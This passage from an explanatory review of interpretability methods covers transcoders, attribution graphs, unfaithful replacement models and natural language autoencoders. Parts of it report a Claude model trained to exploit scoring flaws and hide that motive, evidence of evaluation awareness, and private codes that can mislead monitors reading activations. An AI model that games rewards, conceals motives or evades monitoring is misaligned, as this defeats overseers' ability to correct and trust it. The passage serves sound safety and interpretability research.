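| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 10.72 | 46.6% |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 10.55 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67.0% |

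The later layers can produce an informative certificate, but layers 4 to 16 never can, because their lowest possible limits are above 16.97 bits. In one test prompt, no musician is completely silent on stage, every violinist is a musician, and Mira is a violinist. The prompt ends with "Mira is not completely". The original model continues with "silent", and so does the proxy when the SAE is at layer 24. When the SAE is at layer 12, the proxy produces an exclamation mark.

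Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found two reasons for the difference. The later reconstructions start out more accurate, and the remaining layers amplify their errors less. GPT-2 showed little variation between layers. The method also imposes the 64-feature rule on SAEs whose developers may have trained them with a different one. Delisle and Tan trained their own 64-feature SAE for the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that loss rose by only 0.13 bits, compared with Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's gap of 5.45 bits at layer 16. The models and test texts differ slightly, but a contrast this large suggests that the failures may come more from these SAEs, or from how the method uses them, than from the layers.

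Passing is only weak evidence that the proxy predicts what the model predicts. At layer 20, the limit can fall well below a uniform guess even though the proxy agrees with the model's first choice only 36 percent of the time. Even equal losses would not guarantee equal predictions, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, and two models can agree on that probability while giving every other token a different one.

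Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make a claim only about predictive behavior, not about what individual features mean or cause. In one test, they kept the feature strengths but assigned them to the wrong features, which greatly increased the reconstruction gap in all three models. This shows that the learned directions matter for reconstruction, but they note that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to the shuffle. An uninterpretable dictionary that rebuilt every activation exactly would have a reconstruction gap of zero.

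## Replacement models that match outputs by a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into features but doesn't show how the model computed it. To study the computation, researchers use transcoders, which learn to reproduce a model component's output from its input. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) recalls underappreciating how large a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. If an SAE's features are readable and rebuild the activations well, they validly describe what the activations contain. A transcoder can have readable features and reproduce the component's output well, yet compute that output by a different mechanism.

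### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders usually replace MLP layers. A transcoder has the same design as an SAE, but it takes in the MLP's input and is trained to match the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

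Transcoders make it easier to trace how features affect each other. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to every neuron, so the effect of one SAE feature on a feature in the next layer depends on what else is active. A transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so researchers can calculate directly how much it contributes to a later feature.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to the output of its own MLP layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore represent a signal that the model repeats across many layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer give a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder needs Copenhagen features only in layer 1.

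Swapping every MLP for its reconstruction gives a replacement model. An attribution graph shows how a version of this model produces a particular token on a particular prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the possible output tokens. The value of a link between two features is the strength of the first times the weight connecting it to the second. If features with strengths 2 and 3 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the links have values 1 and −0.6, and the third feature receives a total of 0.4 from them.

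Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so researchers keep only the most influential ones. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for each word's first letter, and lead to features that promote "DAG".

### Exact on one prompt, approximate in general

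The full replacement model runs without corrections from the original, so an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder soon receives activations unlike those it was trained on. For an 18-layer language model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50 percent of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.

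*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 percent agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement on the study's own prompts. The two figures come from different models, transcoders and prompts, so they don't show how much the method has improved. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend checking agreement on the model and task in question.

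An attribution graph is based on a local replacement model, a version of the replacement model built for one prompt. Researchers run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns (how strongly each token position draws on earlier ones) and the factors it uses to rescale activations. They hold these fixed in the local replacement model and add back each layer's reconstruction error, so that every activation and output matches the original exactly.

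As with an SAE, adding the error back guarantees that the replacement's output matches the MLP's on the original prompt, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP computes x², and its transcoder computes 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so we add a constant error of 3 to make them agree. If an intervention then raises x to 4, the MLP outputs 16 but the replacement outputs 8 + 3 = 11.

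The two versions support different claims. Agreement between the full replacement model and the original shows how often transcoder features are enough to reproduce the original's top prediction on similar text. The local replacement matches the original exactly on one prompt, so it can account for that run's output as the sum of the listed contributions and errors, given the recorded attention patterns. Neither result shows that the original reaches its output through the same steps as the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness and test it by making corresponding changes in the original and the local replacement.

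One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The researchers held attention fixed in both models, so the test didn't cover effects that occur through changes in attention. In a separate test on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature.

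Some perturbation tests are easier to pass than they look. With attention fixed, changing a feature is almost guaranteed to have the predicted effect on any feature it feeds directly, because the prediction and the test use the same weights. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, the informative test is to suppress A and measure the change in C.

Attribution graphs also leave out why the model attended where it did. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Neuronpedia, an online interpretability platform, now offers graphs that also break down attention into features, for one small model. In another case, the model refused a request for malware, and the request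 was written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were reconstruction errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah shows how a transcoder can adopt a different mechanism in a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. If ReLU(z) means z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, each output is

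yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them zero in most positions, learns almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...), in the training data. When p made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on p and writes p to the output. The original network doesn't treat p differently from any other input.

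The sparsity penalty favors memorizing p because the original mechanism uses three active features, one for each 1 in p, while the memorized version uses only one. Olah found that memorization depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

For example, the extra feature could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which writes its value to the first three outputs. In Olah's transcoder, the ordinary features for those inputs shifted so that they no longer activated on p. On p, the extra feature equals 1, so the outputs are correct. But if x₁ falls to 0.9, all three outputs fall to 0.9, whereas the original network would give 0.9, 1 and 1. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second input helps determine the first output.

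Transcoders have less room to differ in mechanism from the original model than a model trained only to match its final answer, because each transcoder has to reproduce the output of a single layer. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs match in memory after every step, which would probably force them to be the same. The toy model shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism, although Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

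### Matching derivatives and its limits

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. At p, the original network's Jacobian for the first three inputs and outputs has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the memorizing feature above, all nine entries are 1, so six are wrong even though the output error is zero.

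Olah adds a training penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences between the two Jacobians, which here is 6. Comparing every entry would take too much computation in a large model, so the method compares responses to changes in random directions, which gives the same result on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorizing feature but left some of the ordinary features slightly distorted.

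A transcoder can satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. A feature with large weights and a very negative bias is barely active, so it adds little to the sparsity penalty, but it still has a large derivative. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active features helps significantly.

Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian contains one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones from the other things. A transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to model those weak responses too. Matching derivatives at the training inputs also doesn't guarantee that the transcoder will respond correctly to a large change or an unfamiliar input.

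Sparsity limits how closely a transcoder can match the MLP's Jacobian. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) found that, in the 18-layer model, larger transcoders matched the Jacobian less well than smaller ones. The paper's alternative replaces features with small linear maps, only a few of which are active at a time. Each map can respond to changes in many directions, and the match was better and more stable as the replacement grew. However, the role of some maps is hard to interpret.

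### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Letting features write to later layers gives a replacement model another way to diverge from the original model's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute whether a ≠ b and c ≠ d, where each input is 1 or −1.

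The first layer has four neurons. One computes ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is 1 and b is −1, and another covers the reverse case. The other two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds up the four neurons' outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly, but with enough pressure for sparsity, it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the two steps. Cutting the connection between the original network's layers destroys its answer, but the cross-layer transcoder's circuit has no corresponding connection.

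The training loss favors the shortcut because writing to one more layer adds little to an active feature's penalty, and nothing in the loss rewards keeping the intermediate step. In Ameisen and colleagues' design, the penalty for a feature depends on its strength times the combined length of all the vectors it writes. If a feature of strength 1 writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41. Two separate features that each wrote one of those vectors would have a total length of 2. The penalty also levels off as this product grows, so the extra vector adds even less.

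The researchers suggest adding up the lengths separately for each layer, so that the two options would be penalized equally. They hadn't tested this, and when someone else briefly tried it on a Qwen3 model, it made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

Real models show signs of the same shift toward early layers. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder contributed nearly all of the output, while the contributions of separate transcoders were spread fairly evenly across all layers.

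The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software license. With separate transcoders, general features for present-tense verbs combined with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and these features had a similar effect on an invented license. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to the verb features, and its graph looked like pure memorization.

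The cross-layer account may still be right, because nobody knows the model's actual mechanism. The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect the output. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma came from different developers, so some of the contrast may come from how they were trained.

In a discussion of the Boolean model, one reader suggested testing it on inputs other than 1 and −1. We can try this with a simplified shortcut that has one feature for each input whose answer is yes. One feature is ReLU((a − b) + (c − d) − 3), and the others reverse the sign of one or both differences. The simplified shortcut gives the same answers as the original model on all 16 combinations of 1 and −1. But when a = 2, b = −1, and c = d = 1, the original's first neuron equals 2 and its output is 1, while the shortcut outputs 0.

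The reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that testing on such inputs can expose a false mechanism but can't establish the right one, because different procedures can make the same predictions even there.

### Transcoder features compared with neurons

Researchers use learned features as an alternative to neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) finds that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. The paper defines a neuron feature as one whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, these features made up a minority of the dictionary but roughly half of all feature activity in late layers.

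The other features had a weaker connection to the MLP. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, while the other features alone reached only 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 had a match.

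The Jacobian result is partly true by construction, because an MLP's Jacobian is the sum of its neurons' contributions. Olah's point about superposition also applies, since a real feature spread over many neurons could match the Jacobian poorly. The instability between runs is a separate reason for doubt, as is the finding that removing the contributions of neuron features cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

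Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLPs with their most active neurons plus a learned linear correction. These replacements matched the original model's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match those probabilities, while transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output sparsely.

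Transcoders capture some things that single neurons don't. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest activation was on the phrase 75.6 percent of the time, while the best neuron's almost never was. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as separate features. In a preliminary test on two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

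To test feature recovery against a known answer, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons but uses only 8 at a time, which makes most neurons easy to interpret. They gave an SAE and a transcoder the same dictionary size and limit of 8 active features, then compared the learned features with the true neurons.

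| Method | Normalized reconstruction error | Average similarity to the true output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The similarity is the cosine between each neuron's output vector and the closest learned one, so 1 would be perfect recovery. Transcoders also beat SAEs with other sparsity limits and designs, which supports learning the computation instead of only the activations. But even with the right number of features and a reconstruction error of 1 percent, the transcoder recovered the neurons imperfectly. The average similarity doesn't show whether it missed some neurons entirely or got most of them slightly wrong.

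### Readable circuits from weight-sparse models

Another approach is to make the model itself easier to read. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then pruned them to find the smallest circuit that could perform a given task. A replication confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary models, and that the circuits look interpretable. It also found evidence that the pruned circuits don't work the way the original model does.

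In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a nonsense task the model never learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. A circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 nodes to do similarly well. A small, accurate circuit can therefore be an artifact of the pruning.

Even for real tasks, the remaining parts sometimes behaved differently after pruning. One attention head focused on the name in the sentence in the original model but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit. It still worked there only because the nodes it read from responded almost exclusively to names. A node in another circuit responded to male names before pruning and to female names afterwards.

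The difference also affected predictions. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. The training sentences always paired a man with a woman, so choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender from the second name worked equally well. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a sufficiently accurate circuit, but many of these circuits failed when both names had the same gender, while the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent.

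The replication zeroed pruned nodes, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, so some of these failures may not occur with the original method. The failures also concern the pruning, not the weight-sparse training. One suggested remedy is to remove random or deliberately difficult subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. A search that always removes every outside node can select a circuit for which the effects of those removals cancel out. This is much harder when the removed set keeps changing.

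## Descriptions of activations in natural language

After a sparse autoencoder or transcoder produces features, someone has to describe in words what each one stands for. A newer method skips the features and trains a language model to describe a whole activation. In both cases, the last step turns numbers into sentences, and a sentence can fit the numbers well while making false claims.

### Labels for single features

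A researcher or a language model usually labels a feature by reading the passages where it is most active and writing down what they have in common. Researchers usually test the label by measuring how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a label for what the feature does from a label for something that merely correlates with it.

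Suppose two features are both active inside quotation marks. One raises the probability of a closing quotation mark, and the other raises the probability of slang. The label "text inside quotation marks" perfectly predicts when each feature is active, but it doesn't describe how their effects differ. To test a label for a feature's effect, we have to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which labels for neurons did poorly on causal tests of this kind.

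Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, choose neurons both by what activates them and by what they contribute to the output. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer behavior.

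### A round trip through text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a whole activation without a dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method, and Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a closely related one.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the average of

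‖h − ĥ‖²

over many activations, all rescaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it leads to a smaller error.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which both copies learn from summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Claude writes these summaries when prompted to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point, so they are guesses. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for moving far from the style it learned in the warm start. The reconstructions explain about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in activations after the warm start and 60 to 80 percent after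 full training.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

Editing a description can change what the model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the scaled difference between them to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing rhymes with "mouse" or "house".

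The word "mouse" appeared in the edited description, so the edit might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. But the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

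NLAs have also led researchers to causes of model behavior that they could confirm in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. This suggested that training had taught the model to guess the user's native language. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

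In a more systematic test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and to hide that it did so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data identified the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Auditors without an NLA did so in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

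The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the audited model, so it may have supplied the motive from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that models trained to describe activations often report their own knowledge. Where the motive came from hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find it, but it matters for a claim about what a particular activation contains.

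### Confabulated details

NLA descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other specifics. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true.

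Deleting a single true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although this difference might be expected to reduce it gradually. The difference was also too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any finding by another method.

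These results cover only claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. They don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model believes or plans.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective rewards a description for identifying the right activation, even if nothing it says about what the activation does is true. They imagine a description with two claims, first that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor, the score would stay the same if we deleted the second or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. An intervention could distinguish the true account from the false one, because they predict different changes in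 the model's output.

One objection is that changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered both the reconstruction and the model's behavior, so words about what an activation means do affect the score. Šekrst and Geld accept this but reply that such words raise the score if they move the vector to the right place, whether or not they are true, and that supporting the description required an experiment on the model's behavior.

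NLA descriptions raise a similar doubt about evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested. They indicated such awareness on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations with Claude. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. These results are good evidence that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested, because an activation that registered only how artificial a prompt looks would give the same results.

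The argument shows that a false description can score well, but not how often this happens in a trained NLA.

### A lineup of true and false descriptions

Denamganaï tested this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. For each of 40 conversations, the test compared the NLA's description of one activation with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest in direction to the real activation.

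The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model change one, two or four of the original's claims and keep the rest. In one case, it changed "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 56 to 64 percent of comparisons against these altered versions, where chance is 50 percent. With one claim changed, it won 60.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 47 to 73 percent.

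The size of the errors helps explain this result. The NLA's reconstructions differed from the real activation by about 22 degrees on average. Making one claim in the description false increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description from another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, more than the false claim did.

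However, the experiment assumes that the original description is true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that the source text contradicted or did not support 92.6 percent of the claims from a released NLA for the same model. Many rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result toward 50 percent even if the reconstructor responded well to whether a claim was true. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it.

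### How false descriptions can reconstruct an activation

Denamganaï also reviews an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm-start summaries, which were ordinary for one and deliberately implausible for the other. A language model then judged whether the NLAs' claims were plausible, given the text and general knowledge.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
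|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Implausible summaries | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were still implausible. Training on reconstruction did little to correct these claims, and it made the ordinary NLA's claims less plausible.

One possible explanation is that the few accurate parts of a description contain most of the information the reconstructor needs. Dingeto found some support for this in a released NLA for the same model. Dingeto replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2 percent of claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Reconstruction still worked when the description was paraphrased but got much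 worse when its content words were masked, so it seems to depend more on general meaning than on specific facts.

The false claims could also work as a code. If a verbalizer always wrote "sailor" in place of "baker", the reconstructor could learn to turn "sailor" back into the activation for "baker". Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. Such codes appeared in all five standard runs. A separately trained reconstructor depended much less on the false words, which shows that the code was a convention between the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

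Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the NLAs probably don't rely on exact wording. But these changes preserve the meaning of false claims as well as true ones. A verbalizer that always wrote "sailor" for "baker" could pass these tests, because its reconstructor might respond just as well to "seaman" or the French "marin".

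### Usefulness and confabulation that rise together

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues reported that NLA descriptions can become more useful and less reliable at the same time. They retrained NLAs for three open models and used a language model to judge the descriptions at different stages. They measured usefulness by having the judge answer questions about the source text, its continuation or the model's behavior using only a description. They measured confabulation by having the judge compare each claim in a description with the source text.

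Some questions couldn't be answered from the topic alone. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but differ in who lent the book. At the start of training, the judge typically assigned the right answer about two to three times as much probability when given the correct description as when given one from a similar text. After a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between about 3 and 11.

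During the same training, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. An index combining the two correlated with reconstruction quality at 0.78 to 0.96. In the four released NLAs that Lek and colleagues tested, the source text either contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of claims. The judge could still pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

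One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that the text is giving someone's real name, but it offers three different names, all wrong. A reader could use the description to predict the kind of text that follows, but not to learn the name.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training in their Claude models, so confabulation may not always rise with training. The two studies used different models and judges, and "unsupported" is broader than "false", since a correct claim about what the model expects next may have no support in the text so far.

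### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues proposed Flow-NLA, which changes what the reconstructor has to do, to address a problem with the standard objective: it can fail to reward a true and informative description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description says only that it is horizontal. This rules out half the options but doesn't improve the best single guess. Guessing (1, 0) gives squared errors of 0 and 4 for the two remaining options, an average of 2. Without the description, the errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

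In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between two possible activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a description of the activation as horizontal is enough for the reconstructor to choose (1, 0). The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its description helps the reconstructor across many noise levels.

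| Model | Training method | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per description | Questions about the text answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
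| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced unsupported claims by 8.5 to 17 percentage points while keeping the descriptions about as useful for answering questions about the text. It was slightly worse for predicting the behavior of two of the three models. Most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward is still higher for whatever helps predict the activation, whether or not it is true.

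Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for distinguishing true descriptions from closely matched false ones, which would train NLAs on the task they failed in the lineup. Nobody has tested this yet. The training would need descriptions known to be true, which are easy to get for claims about the input text but not for claims about the model's plans.

### Making the model easier to check

Dingeto instead changes the model that the NLA describes. The method, called RECAP, chooses some content in advance, such as whether certain words appeared recently in the text. While the language model trains, simple linear predictors try to read this content from its activations. The model minimizes

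language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the second goal matters. This encourages the model to store the chosen content in a form that a probe can read. A new probe, trained separately, can then check what an NLA says about it.

In the artificial scenarios, NLAs trained on RECAP models described the chosen content almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, 44 to 46 percent of the words the NLA reported were in the text, compared with about 6 percent without RECAP. The probe was more reliable than the NLA. It ranked a true claim above a false one in about 96 percent of pairs, compared with 82 percent without RECAP.

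Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in a description with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. This removed about 87 percent of the score's usual penalty for a false word. With RECAP, the probe still ranked true claims above these false ones about 95 percent of the time, but without it the figure was 51 percent, which is close to chance.

RECAP has to be part of the model's training, and it helps only with content that someone chose beforehand. For other words, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. RECAP also doesn't show that the model uses the content. In one test, patching the activation that held the content hardly changed the model's behavior.

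### Use in monitoring

Šekrst and Geld recommend separating the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part about what the activation does, and treating the second part as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. They also recommend reporting how often an NLA's checkable claims are false, as a warning about the claims that can't be checked. But they note that independent checks are hardest to find where NLAs would be most valuable, such as for a hidden goal that nobody planted and that is never stated in the model's output.

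NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run one on every token of a long transcript.

A description can be useful for monitoring even if its details are wrong, as long as it leads someone to investigate. Deciding that a model is safe because the descriptions mention nothing suspicious is much riskier. In Anthropic's December 3 statement, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) calls for better monitoring of activations because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey describes Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, as much better at this than earlier Claude models.

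## Concept bottlenecks that carry more than their named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "has a hooked beak", and then predicts its answer from those scores alone. The explanation is therefore part of how the model reaches its answer, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes a model that works the same way without the description. However, a concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests.

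### The architecture and its guarantee

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which an encoder g turns an input x into concept scores ĉ, and a second function f turns the scores into a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

One of their tasks was to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing color. Another was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs. The training examples need annotations for both the concepts and the label.

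There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, f learns to predict labels from the true concepts, while g separately learns to predict the concepts. In sequential training, f learns from g's scores instead. Joint training adjusts both functions at once to minimize

label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much weight the concepts get. On the bird task, the error rate was 24 percent with independent training and 19.9 percent with joint training, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

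Users can also correct a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact, they can set its score to "absent" and rerun f. Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of a model's mistakes this way substantially improved its accuracy.

In a concept bottleneck model, g maps the input to concept scores and f maps those scores to a label, so the label depends on the input only through the scores. Two photographs with the same scores must get the same label. This holds for every input and any choice of g and f, so it doesn't establish what the scores mean. It would still hold if we swapped the names of two concepts, or if g encoded the whole photograph in one number. To check that the scores match their names, Koh and colleagues rely on concept accuracy, which measures how well g predicts the true concepts.

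### Two scores for "has wings"

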